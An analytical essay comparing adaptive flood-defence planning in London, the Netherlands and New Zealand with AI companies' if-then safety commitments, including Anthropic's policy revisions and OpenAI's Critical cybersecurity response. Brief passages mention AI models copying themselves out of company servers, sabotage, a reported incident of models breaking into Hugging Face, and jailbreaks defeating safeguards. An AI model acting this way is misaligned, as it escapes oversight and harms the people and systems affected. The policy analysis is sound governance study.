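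Signposts for the same problem can differ greatly in timeliness. Haasnoot and colleagues generated many artificial weather records for a future that warms by 4 degrees Celsius by 2100, and tested when the change would become statistically detectable. In half of the records, a trend in the yearly rainfall deficit became significant at the 5 percent level between about 2025 and 2035. A trend in average summer river flow did not become significant in half of the records until 2035 to 2045.

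A planner who accepts weaker evidence can act sooner. Haasnoot and colleagues suggest treating a significance level below 5 percent as a strong signal, 5 to 15 percent as moderate, and 15 to 25 percent as weak. A weak signal may justify further research or cheap preparations, but a government would normally want a strong one before building a flood barrier. If the barrier would take 20 to 30 years to complete and the harm from being late is severe, they think that a weak signal may be enough and that planners may sometimes have to decide before any signal appears.

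### False alarms and missed signals

A few stormy years can look like a trend when nothing has changed, and a few calm ones can hide a real trend. Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans (2019), in *Assessing the Capacity of Adaptive Policy Pathways to Adapt on Time*, calculated the chance of each mistake for the Afsluitdijk, the 32-kilometer dam that separates the IJsselmeer from the Wadden Sea. For a signpost reading S and a trigger T,

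chance of a false alarm = probability that S ≥ T if conditions are the same as today

chance of a missed signal = probability that S < T if conditions have reached the tipping point

Raising the trigger makes false alarms rarer and missed signals more common. A good signpost has a range of trigger values for which both errors are unlikely.

Dutch standards require the dam to provide 1-in-10,000-year protection. In the plan that Raso and colleagues tested, the government would renovate the dam and reconsider it around 2050. If the yearly chance of failure had risen to 1 in 5,000, the government would raise the dam. If the chance had fallen to 1 in 12,000, the government could remove part of the dam's outer core and give more room to nature and recreation. The risk could change if the sea rose at a different rate or storm surges became stronger or weaker.

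As a signpost, the rate of sea-level rise, averaged over ten years, detected a faster rise with very little error. But if storm surges grew stronger while the sea kept rising at its current rate, readings at the tipping point were almost indistinguishable from today's. Raso and colleagues had more success with the highest water level of each year, averaged over 20 years. It responds to both sea-level rise and storm surges, and it kept both kinds of error low whichever of the two had changed.

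They then multiplied the chance of each error by its cost and added the results. The total was lowest with a trigger between 2.3 and 2.6 meters, depending on which cause had changed. The calculation leaves out the probability of the tipping point, so planners can use it even when they disagree about that probability. A planner confident that storms would not get worse would still want a higher trigger. The choice is partly political, because the people who pay for a needless dam are often different from those who would be flooded without it.

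The same calculation shows when monitoring is not worth relying on. A very low trigger always goes off, which amounts to acting immediately, and a very high one never goes off. If every trigger in between leaves a large risk of one error or the other, Raso and colleagues suggest finding a better signpost or using a fixed plan that is robust from the start.

This problem arose with the option of a smaller dam. No trigger for the yearly maximum could reliably detect a fall in risk to 1 in 12,000, probably because that is only a sixth below the required standard of 1 in 10,000, while 1 in 5,000 is double the standard. Adding adjusted data from four nearby gauges made errors much less likely but did not eliminate them. Even this result may be too favorable, because it assumes the gauges provide independent information, and a single storm can affect all of them.

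Averaging also delays detection. If the water is rising steadily, a 20-year average describes conditions about ten years ago. A planner using such an average for the sea wall would have to add ten years to the lead time. At 10 millimeters a year, that would lower the trigger from 30 centimeters to 20.

Coastal scientists in New Zealand have tried counting floods instead. The worst floods are too rare to give a useful warning, so they used smaller ones to predict them. Their tipping point was five occurrences in ten years of a water level that now has a 1 percent chance of occurring in any year. The trigger was five occurrences in ten years of a level with a 5 percent chance, and the early warning was five occurrences of a level with an 18 percent chance.

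They applied this design to six New Zealand tide gauges under three scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions. The median starting year for the ten-year period was 2030 for the early warning, 2043 for the trigger and 2054 for the tipping point. The 11 years between the trigger and the tipping point would be too short to replace a wall if the work took 20 years. Because the timing was uncertain, they had 80 percent confidence that the early warning would come before the tipping point, but only 50 percent confidence that the trigger would. They could have raised their confidence in the trigger by counting smaller floods, at the risk of setting it off decades too soon.

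The New Zealand triggers did not work everywhere. In Zanzibar and at Cabo San Lucas in Mexico, the highest water levels are only slightly above ordinary high tides, so a small rise in sea level turns rare floods into common ones. The warning, trigger and tipping point there came close together, and the warnings had already begun. At Cuxhaven in Germany and Galveston in Texas, where storm surges cause the worst floods, all three came later and their likely dates overlapped more. The scientists had to choose different flood levels and counts for these places.

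The New Zealand calculations also assume that storm patterns will stay the same as the sea rises. The Afsluitdijk study shows why this matters, since its simpler signpost missed changes in storms. The scientists recommend watching social and economic signs as well, such as insurers withdrawing from an area.

### Keeping later actions possible

A trigger is of little use if an earlier decision has ruled out the action it was meant to start. Planners call this lock-in. At the IJsselmeer, the government could deal with flooding by letting the lake rise along with the sea or by using large pumps to hold the lake at its present level. If it chose the pumps, it could no longer raise the lake to store more fresh water.

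Haasnoot and colleagues estimated that the country would not need a much higher lake before about 2080. But if people built homes along the shore before then, raising the lake might become impractical. They proposed planning rules that allowed only adaptable buildings outside the dikes. When sluices and dams came due for maintenance, engineers could also replace them with structures that would work at higher or lower lake levels.

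DAPP's developers use a fictional river, the Waas, to show how lock-in affects the choice of a pathway. Low water stops boats there for an average of 29 days a year, and the planners want to reduce this to about seven. They test each option against 30 futures, with ten weather sequences for each of three climates. Medium-sized ships meet the target for only a year or so. Small ships or large-scale dredging meet it for the whole century, but choosing either at the start commits the planners to a large measure they may not need for decades. Small-scale dredging is cheaper and lasts until late in the century in most futures, but not as long if the climate changes a great deal. The preferred plan begins with small-scale dredging and keeps the larger measures available. Meanwhile, the planners monitor low water and find places to dispose of the extra soil.

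Planning rules that preserve this flexibility can prevent people from using their land as they wish, and switching from one action to another may mean removing or modifying what is already there. Including these transfer costs can make a gradual pathway much more expensive. The increase depends on when the switch happens, so a planner who cannot date the tipping point cannot be sure that starting small will be cheaper.

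## How have these methods performed in water and defense planning?

London has had an adaptive flood plan since 2012, and the Netherlands and New Zealand adopted similar approaches over the next few years. All three have since revised their plans or guidance. It is harder to find a case in which a signpost reached its trigger and prompted a major project. Most of the large projects are not due for decades, so these cases show more about how institutions monitor and revise their plans than about whether they act in time.

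### London moves its deadlines

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan covers 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion. They rely on 330 kilometers of walls and embankments and nine major barriers and gates, including the Thames Barrier, which closes to keep storm tides out of central London. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, checks ten indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten years. The indicators include sea level, river flows, the condition of the defenses, barrier closures and public attitudes.

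The Thames Estuary 2100 plan sets how high the walls must be but allows the dates for raising them to change. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes what changed in the plan's first full update.

| Action | Deadline in 2012 plan | Deadline in 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defenses downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defenses upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
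| Choose how to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the upgrade or replacement working | 2070 | 2070 |

The method's clearest success in London is bringing the upstream work forward by 15 years, but tide gauge readings did not prompt the change. According to the Environment Agency's monitoring report, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the sea rose by about 3.6 millimeters a year between 1990 and 2018, close to the original plan's projection. The agency set an earlier date because it now used the highest scenario in the UK's 2018 climate projections and had raised its estimate of current high spring tides. One of the plan's main deadlines therefore moved largely because of a new forecast, even though the plan was designed to depend less on forecasts.

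The first five-year review, the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), found that sea level rose about 4.5 millimeters a year from 1999 to 2014, slightly faster than the plan's projection. The average rate over 70 years was slower than the projection, so the gauge record alone could have been used to argue for either speeding up the work or delaying it.

The agency brought the decision on the barrier forward for a different reason, to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction. It also raised its estimate of the planning time for the downstream work from five years to between 10 and 15. With a 2040 deadline, 15 years of planning would have had to begin in 2025, even if construction took no time. The first estimate of planning time was too low by a factor of two or three, although engineers have been building flood walls for centuries.

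### Counting barrier closures

The agency wants to close the barrier no more than 50 times a year on average, because frequent closures leave too little time for maintenance and make the barrier less reliable. Higher walls upstream would let more high tides pass safely, so the barrier would close less often. The number of closures is therefore a signpost for raising the upstream walls.

The annual number of Thames Barrier closures is a very noisy indicator. The barrier closed 50 times between mid-2013 and mid-2014, but only two other years up to mid-2020 had more than ten closures. That one bad year did not breach the limit, because the limit applies to the average. Carbon Brief's *Risk and uncertainty* (2014) also reports that 38 of the first 43 closures that season were to reduce river flooding and only five were for tides. Carbon Brief saw a steady increase over the decades, from four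 closures in the 1980s to 35 in the 1990s and more than 100 after 2000, but in 2021 the Environment Agency found no statistically significant increase in the annual number.

The operators can also change the number of closures. The agency plans to stop using the barrier against river floods in west London by 2035, which would reduce closures and help preserve the barrier. A fall in closures after 2035 would therefore not mean that the estuary had become safer. Flood risk in parts of west London would rise, although the agency says it will work with communities on other protection.

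The Greenwich Wire (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in August that senior Environment Agency officials thought the Thames Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060 because its gates were being used more than they had expected. Closures could reach 50 a year by 2035. A new barrier would cost at least £20 billion and could take 30 years to build. That estimate is in line with the history of the existing barrier, which began operating in 1982, 29 years after the flood that led to it. On that timescale, work would have to start between 2020 and 2030, but the published deadline for choosing an option is 2040. The agency responded that it was assessing its options.

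Other indicators have also been difficult to use. About 93 percent of the river flows the agency analyzed had increased over 30 years, but the agency could not tell whether the increases were due to chance. It canceled its survey of public attitudes because of the pandemic.

### Who has to act

One indicator, the share of defenses in the required condition, did fall just below its 98 percent target, dropping from 98.6 percent to 97.5 percent. The agency responded with routine maintenance, giving priority to repairing the substandard defenses. This is the closest example in the London record of a trigger that led to action.

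The agency maintains only 12 percent of the fixed defenses, or 39 percent by length, and landowners and other organizations are responsible for the rest. Along much of the river in London, an 1879 law lets the agency do work that owners neglect and charge them for it. Elsewhere it has no express power to make owners maintain their walls. Today in the Markets cites a review for the mayor of London which found that only 9 of the 126 kilometers of defenses west of the barrier were high enough to last beyond 2050. Many different owners therefore have a great deal to build before the earlier deadline.

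The Environment Agency has been more active in keeping later options open. Its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options for the barrier and explains that officials need rights to the land for all of them until they choose one. Officials have mapped two areas for a possible new barrier, of 4 and 7 square kilometers, and aim to secure the land by 2050, which would be too late if the new barrier had to be working by then.

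### The Dutch warning about the sea

The Dutch Delta Programme, which covers flood protection and fresh water, has a separate Signal Group to look out for change. The group began with ten experts from research institutes. It advises the Delta Commissioner every year, according to the Delta Programme's *Signal Group* page. Ministries, provinces, water boards and municipalities share the job of acting on the advice, and the program reassesses its strategies every six years.

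One of the group's first warnings, in 2017, was that sea-level rise might accelerate beyond the program's scenarios. Haasnoot and colleagues reported a year later that the warning had led to more research but had not changed or hastened the work. Research is the easiest response for an institution, and nobody had specified what evidence would require more. The program defined its signals as trends or changes in frequency, without threshold values. Strictly speaking, it had signposts but no triggers, so the Commissioner was not required to act on a warning.

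Some participants doubted they needed the new system, because the program already used scenarios and reviewed its plans every six years. Later events partly support their objection. In 2021, after severe floods in Limburg and new climate reports, the Signal Group raised the possibility of "transformative strategies" (Delta Programme, 2021). The broad reassessment came with the second scheduled review, which began in mid-2023. HHNK's *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*, an article from a regional water authority, describes that review as the basis for the 2027 program. All eight planning areas expected to adjust their strategies. It is hard to know how much the annual warnings contributed to this reassessment and how much the scheduled review would have produced without them.

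Carrying out the plans is a separate problem. The Delta Programme estimated that the Netherlands was about 10 percent of the way to its goal of climate resilience by 2050, with a large margin of uncertainty. In *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea level rise*, a group of Dutch scientists and policymakers recommended studying how much early warning systems can help people make timely decisions. They also found that scientists and policymakers worked together too little.

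The pattern extends beyond the Netherlands. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* (Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues, 2017) cites research suggesting that governments often fail to implement adaptation plans, or carry out only the smaller measures in them. Monitoring is also difficult to sustain. The people who collect the data become cynical if officials keep changing the indicators, but if the indicators never change, collecting them can become a routine in which staff produce reports without learning anything.

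### New Zealand's unfunded pathways

New Zealand's Ministry for the Environment built its 2017 coastal guidance around adaptive pathways and updated it in 2024. The guidance advises but does not bind local councils, which do the monitoring and must decide how to respond. The planning law in force when the ministry wrote the guidance required councils to report on their monitoring at least every five years and to begin reviewing plan provisions after ten. Since 2017, scientists have added local land movement to the country's sea-level projections. Where the coast is sinking, this can make the projected date for reaching a threshold decades earlier.

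Hawke's Bay, on the North Island's east coast, was an early test. Three councils formed a joint committee with Māori groups in 2014, and by 2018 community panels had recommended a pathway for each vulnerable stretch of coast. The councils then could not agree on which of them should pay, so they brought in a retired judge to review the question, and in 2022 they agreed that the regional council should take charge. Deciding who was responsible took longer than the panels had taken to choose the pathways. If a trigger had been reached during those four years, there would have been no budget for responding to it.

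### Planning for capabilities in defense

Military planners use a different method, capabilities-based planning, in which they ask what their forces must be able to do across many contingencies without predicting which one will occur. During the Cold War the Pentagon designed its forces mainly to fight the Soviet Union, and in the 1990s it planned for two regional wars, with Iraq and North Korea as the usual examples. The 2001 Quadrennial Defense Review shifted attention from who an enemy might be to how it might fight.

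Paul Davis of RAND wrote a standard account of the method in 2002. He advised planners to test each option under widely varying conditions, such as short warning or the loss of an ally, and then choose among the options within a budget. Choosing proved difficult. In 2003 the Pentagon set up a joint process for deciding which capabilities it needed. Five years later the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that individual services had sponsored almost 70 percent of the proposals, with little joint involvement, and that virtually every proposal that completed the process had been approved. The Pentagon ordered an end to the process in 2025.

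Rivalry between the services explains some of this, but the method also makes it easy to ask for more. Almost any weapon is useful in some contingency, so a planner who lists enough contingencies can justify nearly everything. Comparing costs and regrets in RDM is meant to prevent this, but it requires someone with the authority to reject the losing options.

American homeland security planners had the opposite problem, because their set of scenarios was small and fixed. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, officials wrote 15 national planning scenarios. Twelve concerned terrorism, and the other three were a hurricane, an earthquake and an influenza pandemic. Planners worked out what each scenario would demand and used the results to list target capabilities for state and local governments. The scenarios continued to shape that list after the threats had changed, including after Hurricane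 Katrina killed more than 1,000 people in 2005.

The bias affects the more specialized capabilities, since many of the others, such as evacuation and emergency medical care, are useful in any disaster. Equipment that helps only against terrorists could be useful in up to 12 of the 15 scenarios, but equipment that helps only in natural disasters in at most three. Ranking equipment by the number of scenarios it serves in effect treats terrorism as four times as important as everything else, a weighting nobody has defended. An RDM analyst who counts the futures in which a plan succeeds can make the same mistake, even with thousands of futures, if most of them are variations on one danger.

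In 2011 a presidential directive replaced this system with a new national preparedness goal, and state and local governments began to assess the threats in their own areas. The scenarios had no signposts, so no one was required to revise them sooner in response to a particular observation.

### Conditions that AI planners lack

Planning was easier in the water cases because the danger grew slowly, officials could measure it, a public authority was responsible for the plan, and engineers had some idea how long the work would take. The table compares London's position with that of people planning for dangerous AI capabilities.

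| Condition | Thames estuary | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Slow change | Yes | No |
| Measurable variable | Yes for sea level, less so for closures | In part |
| One responsible authority | One agency plans, but many owners must act | No |
| Known lead times | Roughly, after a large correction | For some safeguards |

At 3.6 millimeters a year, the sea rises by less than 2 centimeters between the agency's five-year reviews, so one inconclusive review does little harm. If someone had monitored AI on the same schedule starting in September 2021, the first reading would have come more than a year before the release of ChatGPT, and the next in the month OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution. AI planners can take readings more often, but they have no equivalent of the Thames sea-level record, which goes back to 1911 and shows ordinary variation.

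A tide gauge's reading also doesn't depend on who bears the consequences, but people change their behavior when a measurement has bad consequences for them. Hermans and colleagues describe a water company that required central approval for equipment replacements above a certain price. Its engineers ordered the parts separately to stay below the limit. An AI developer that must delay a product if a test score passes a threshold has a similar reason to look for ways to stay below it.

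The lack of a single authority over AI may be the hardest problem to solve. The Environment Agency can write one plan for the whole estuary and negotiate with the owners of the walls. AI companies compete with one another and answer to different governments, so a trigger that one company adopts does not bind the others. Hawke's Bay had only three councils, all under the same national law, and they still took four years to settle who was in charge.

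AI planners have one advantage because they can take some actions very quickly. A company can decide to withhold a new model on the day it sees a worrying test result, whereas London may need 30 years to replace the Thames Barrier. A late signal can therefore still be useful. The advantage disappears once a company has published a model's weights, because it cannot recall the copies. It is also smaller for safeguards that take time to build, such as security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves.

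## Are AI companies' if-then commitments adaptive pathways?

AI companies' if-then commitments are only partly adaptive pathways. Like adaptive pathways, frontier safety frameworks tie prepared responses to observations, but the companies have planned their first responses in much more detail than their later ones. In February 2026 Anthropic also withdrew its promise to pause if a required safeguard was not ready.

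### Karnofsky's tripwires

Holden Karnofsky, who worked on if-then commitments with METR in 2023, explained them for policymakers in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer begins by choosing a "tripwire" capability. Karnofsky's main example is the ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model has the tripwire capability if it gives that person a substantial chance of success, such as more than 10 percent.

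The developer promises to release such a model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice from it, and to store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. If it cannot do both, it should neither release the model nor keep it, which in practice means pausing development when the tripwire looks close.

In DAPP's terms, the tripwire is a tipping point, because ordinary safeguards stop being adequate once a model has the capability. The trigger should come earlier, so Karnofsky recommends leaving a buffer and acting when tests suggest the capability is near.

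The most direct test would be to give novices a laboratory and the model and count how many produced a weapon, which is out of the question. Karnofsky suggests several substitutes. Novices could attempt similar laboratory work with a harmless microbe. A human expert could play the part of a future model in a chat window, and researchers could turn the most useful exchanges into automated questions. The cheapest and most common test is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. A model that answers badly is unlikely to be much help with a weapon, but good answers don't settle whether a model is dangerous, because it may still be no substitute for an expert.

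Someone who doubts that the capability will ever arrive can expect such a commitment to require little more than the testing. The commitment also gives engineers a list of safeguards to build. Karnofsky thought such commitments were a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents, and he doubted that voluntary promises would stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He hoped that regulators could begin to write proven commitments into law within about two years. Until then, a company could include an escape clause that released it if a rival without such commitments was close to building a more capable model.

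### The frameworks in 2026

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and the second if it can replace the scarce experts needed to invent new kinds. The other two cover AI systems with enough access and independence to commit serious sabotage, and AI that automates research.

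For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two lists are similar for known weapons. Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, vetting for users who need exemptions, and controls against theft of the model's weights. The lists differ widely for automated research, where Anthropic plans to run ambitious security projects, log and analyze all its critical development work, and publish reports on the results. It recommends that developers across the industry show that even users backed by the strongest states could not do significantly more catastrophic harm with the model, whether by using the product or stealing the weights.

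Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. If their case for proceeding depends heavily on rivals' models posing similar risks anyway, they need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints directors.

OpenAI judged its 2026 models under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes its two capability levels. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm and also needs safeguards during development. An internal safety group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide.

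Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies on Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The company uses early-warning evaluations to look for models approaching these levels, and says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches one (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added a second set, called Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the new levels but calls the governance section thin and finds that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

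The three companies' thresholds do not all cover the same capabilities. Anthropic has no threshold for hacking, so a model could reach OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity without its hacking ability crossing any of Anthropic's thresholds.

### Comparing the frameworks with DAPP

| Part of a pathway | What the companies have | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Keeping catastrophic risk low or acceptable | Weak, with no measurable limit |
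| Signpost | Capability evaluations | Present, but mostly internal |
| Trigger | Capability thresholds | Present, but hard to read |
| Prepared action | Specific safeguards for the nearer thresholds | Weak for the later ones |
| Lead time | Public goals for building some safeguards | Mostly missing |
| Next action if the first fails | Pausing, largely at the company's discretion | Weak |
| Revision rule | Change logs and approval procedures at some companies | Weak, with no stated conditions for a change |

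The vague objective also causes problems in later rows of the table. Dutch planners could estimate when the IJsselmeer would stop meeting its objective because they had said how often shortages were acceptable. AI companies have set no equivalent standard. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored how well 12 companies defined the risk they would tolerate, and none reached 25 percent. Most companies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any way to measure them, so two people can agree on a model's abilities and still disagree about whether its safeguards are adequate.

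*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds that the three companies have clear internal triggers but no external signposts or agreed pathways for adapting to a wider crisis. For example, a model might copy itself out of a company's computers but fail to improve itself further. The company may have a test for the escape, but it does not know how cloud providers and governments would respond, and they do not know what it would do next. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies and agencies file their responses to such scenarios in advance. They could post a bond and forfeit it if they failed to act.

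### How large a buffer would the lead time require?

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set a numerical buffer. It required the company to test its models every three months, using tests that would give a warning while a model still needed six times as much "effective compute" to reach the threshold. This measure combines the computing power used in training with gains from more efficient algorithms.

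Effective compute grows by multiplication, so the rule for a sea wall, which subtracts the rise expected during the lead time, has to become a power:

safety buffer = (yearly growth factor)^(lead time + monitoring interval), with both times in years

Anthropic uses ninefold growth a year as an illustration. The lead time for its ASL-3 protections is less clear. The company put them into effect in May 2025, seven months after it published an outline of the planned safeguards in October 2024 and 20 months after it first described the ASL-3 standard. The table shows the buffer that each lead time would require.

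| Lead time | Testing every 3 months | Testing every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6-fold | 11-fold |
| 20 months | 67-fold | 117-fold |

A sixfold buffer is almost exactly right for the shorter lead time and the original testing schedule, but far too small for the longer lead time. The actual lead time is probably between the two, because some of the work was already under way when Anthropic published its outline. Capability may also jump without a matching increase in effective compute.

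In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the testing interval to six months and replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates of how much further development would improve a model. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that one set of tests was not designed to establish the buffer, and that the company's methods could not give confident predictions.

### Anthropic acts on a doubt

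In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. Anthropic (2026), in a post explaining its later rewrite of the policy, describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Anthropic helped with a large trial in which people did real laboratory work, but those results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

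The policy had covered this kind of doubt since October 2024, when Anthropic began to require a positive case that each model was far enough below the thresholds. If the company could not make that case, it had to act. This rule leads to more false alarms but fewer missed dangers. That is sensible when a false alarm does little harm, and Anthropic reports that the burden of ASL-3 on its operations was reasonable. The engineers had also prepared the safeguards in advance, like the planner in the earlier example who keeps a safeguard on standby (Plan D).

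Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act, but the precaution rested on "we could not rule it out", which is a weak argument for imposing costs on others. Mengesha points to experiments on climate cooperation in which people stopped contributing when they were unsure where the catastrophic threshold was, even though they wanted the cooperative outcome.

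A similar doubt arose over automated research, where acting on it would have been more demanding. If a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the policy then in force required the company to explain how it had reduced the risks from a misaligned model to an acceptable level. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, which covered some of what the required explanation would have. Two weeks later, a new version of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one.

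The new threshold has been hard to define too, and Anthropic has revised it twice. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of the normal rate of progress in AI capabilities, plausibly caused by automation, that seems likely to accelerate further. Steady progress does not count, even if it would have been much slower without AI. METR's autumn estimate put Anthropic close to double the normal rate, but Anthropic's own figure could be lower because it compares progress with the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much.

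### OpenAI reaches its highest level

OpenAI had less warning. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, the company announced stronger safeguards and more testing. It later rated several models High in cybersecurity, including GPT-5.6 Sol. In early August 2026, a few days of tests on an unfinished model called Astra suggested it might be Critical.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company decided on the evening of August 6 that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and announced its decision the next day. The company paused activities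 involving Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days later, shows how much work remained. The company had paused reinforcement learning (a late stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold, and many research tasks were waiting for more secure computers. The new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it covered. If staff could not dismiss a serious alarm within 30 minutes, they were expected to stop the activity.

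On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra later that month, at first limiting its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers. OpenAI (2026) updated the released model's safety documentation on September 22, less than seven weeks after the first warning.

This was fast, and some of the measures were expensive, which counts against the view that companies ignore their own triggers. But OpenAI had specified the trigger in more detail than the response. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out what it would do about Critical capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI was still defining some of its security requirements for research while activities that needed them were on hold.

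The framework was also not the only reason for OpenAI's response. The company had already begun to tighten security after a July incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved in that attack. OpenAI cited both the incident and the test results as reasons for slowing down, so it is hard to know how much it would have done if it had only had the test results.

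The trigger also came late. OpenAI promises safeguards for Critical models during development, but it only discovered that Astra might be Critical after building a version capable enough to cause concern. Before August, its closest monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. With a buffer, OpenAI would have had to apply these safeguards while its best model was still at the High level. It has promised to revise the framework to cover training and release together.

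### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In its earlier policies, Anthropic publicly committed not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, from February 24, 2026, removed this commitment. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organization GovAI, that Karnofsky led the rewrite.

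The company now promises to delay in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. It will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
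- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. It will delay until it at least matches their precautions.

A single careless rival near the front cancels both promises, and that may also be when the danger is greatest. Anthropic says it might still pause in that case, which a later revision made explicit, but it no longer has to. It also admits that it will often know too little about its rivals to tell which situation it is in.

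Anthropic gives several reasons for the change. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Its thresholds had proved ambiguous, and the US federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. No single company could provide some of the safeguards it might need at higher levels. RAND says its highest security standard for model weights, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that the old policy discouraged honesty, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force the company into a costly pause.

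The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger that might have moved governments to act. They do not expect the same reaction to a report in which a company admits to an unacceptable risk and releases the model anyway. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without adopting the new reporting.

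The old promise was weaker than many people thought. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version widened the exception to cover any rival that was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting people who believed the promise was binding. They doubted that the company would ever have paused, and after some hesitation they decided that the rewrite was better than keeping a promise it would not honor.

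Still, the starting point has changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if its rivals didn't have them. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will raise them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. When companies know little about each other's precautions, the default is now to go ahead with weaker safeguards rather than keep strong ones.

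### Learning or retreat

Planners are supposed to revise an adaptive plan, so a change is not a failure in itself. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. It could have been learning better ways to keep the risk low, or retreating by accepting more risk because the original promise had become inconvenient. The company's motives are hard to observe, but its stated reasons are public, and some are easier to check than others.

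In 2024 Anthropic decided that a model that reached the company's original threshold for surviving and copying itself on its own did not need ASL-3 safeguards after all. It kept the threshold as a checkpoint that would prompt more tests. The decision rested on a claim about how dangerous the capability was, which outside experts could test. If they agreed, the change counted as learning, even though it reduced what the company had to do.

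The testing schedule is a less clear case. Anthropic had completed one round of tests three days late and concluded that frequent deadlines led to rushed, poorer work. Doubling the interval may well have improved the tests, but it also gave models more time to improve between them. In the same revision, the company dropped its numerical buffer instead of enlarging it.

In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the biological danger came from many users getting around the safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that defeats a model's restrictions) than through theft by a few employees. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic could have made it a year earlier, and a company that decides a requirement is unnecessary just as it comes due should expect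 outsiders to be suspicious.

Version 3.0 looks more like a retreat, although a candid one. Anthropic still recommends the stronger safeguards to the whole industry, but it concluded that it could not promise them alone. It was also acting on a forecast. Anthropic describes a scenario in which it pauses and its rivals do not, and writes that "this situation has not yet arisen". The company could have kept its promise and stated what evidence about rivals would release it.

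In DAPP, planners who find an action impossible look for another way to reach the same objective. Anthropic mainly substituted disclosure. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally, and a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as nonbinding. It has since given the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Over the life of the policy, the company has increased what it must publish and reduced what it must do before going ahead at future thresholds. Reports may lead governments or customers to demand better safeguards, but they do not themselves prevent the theft of model weights.

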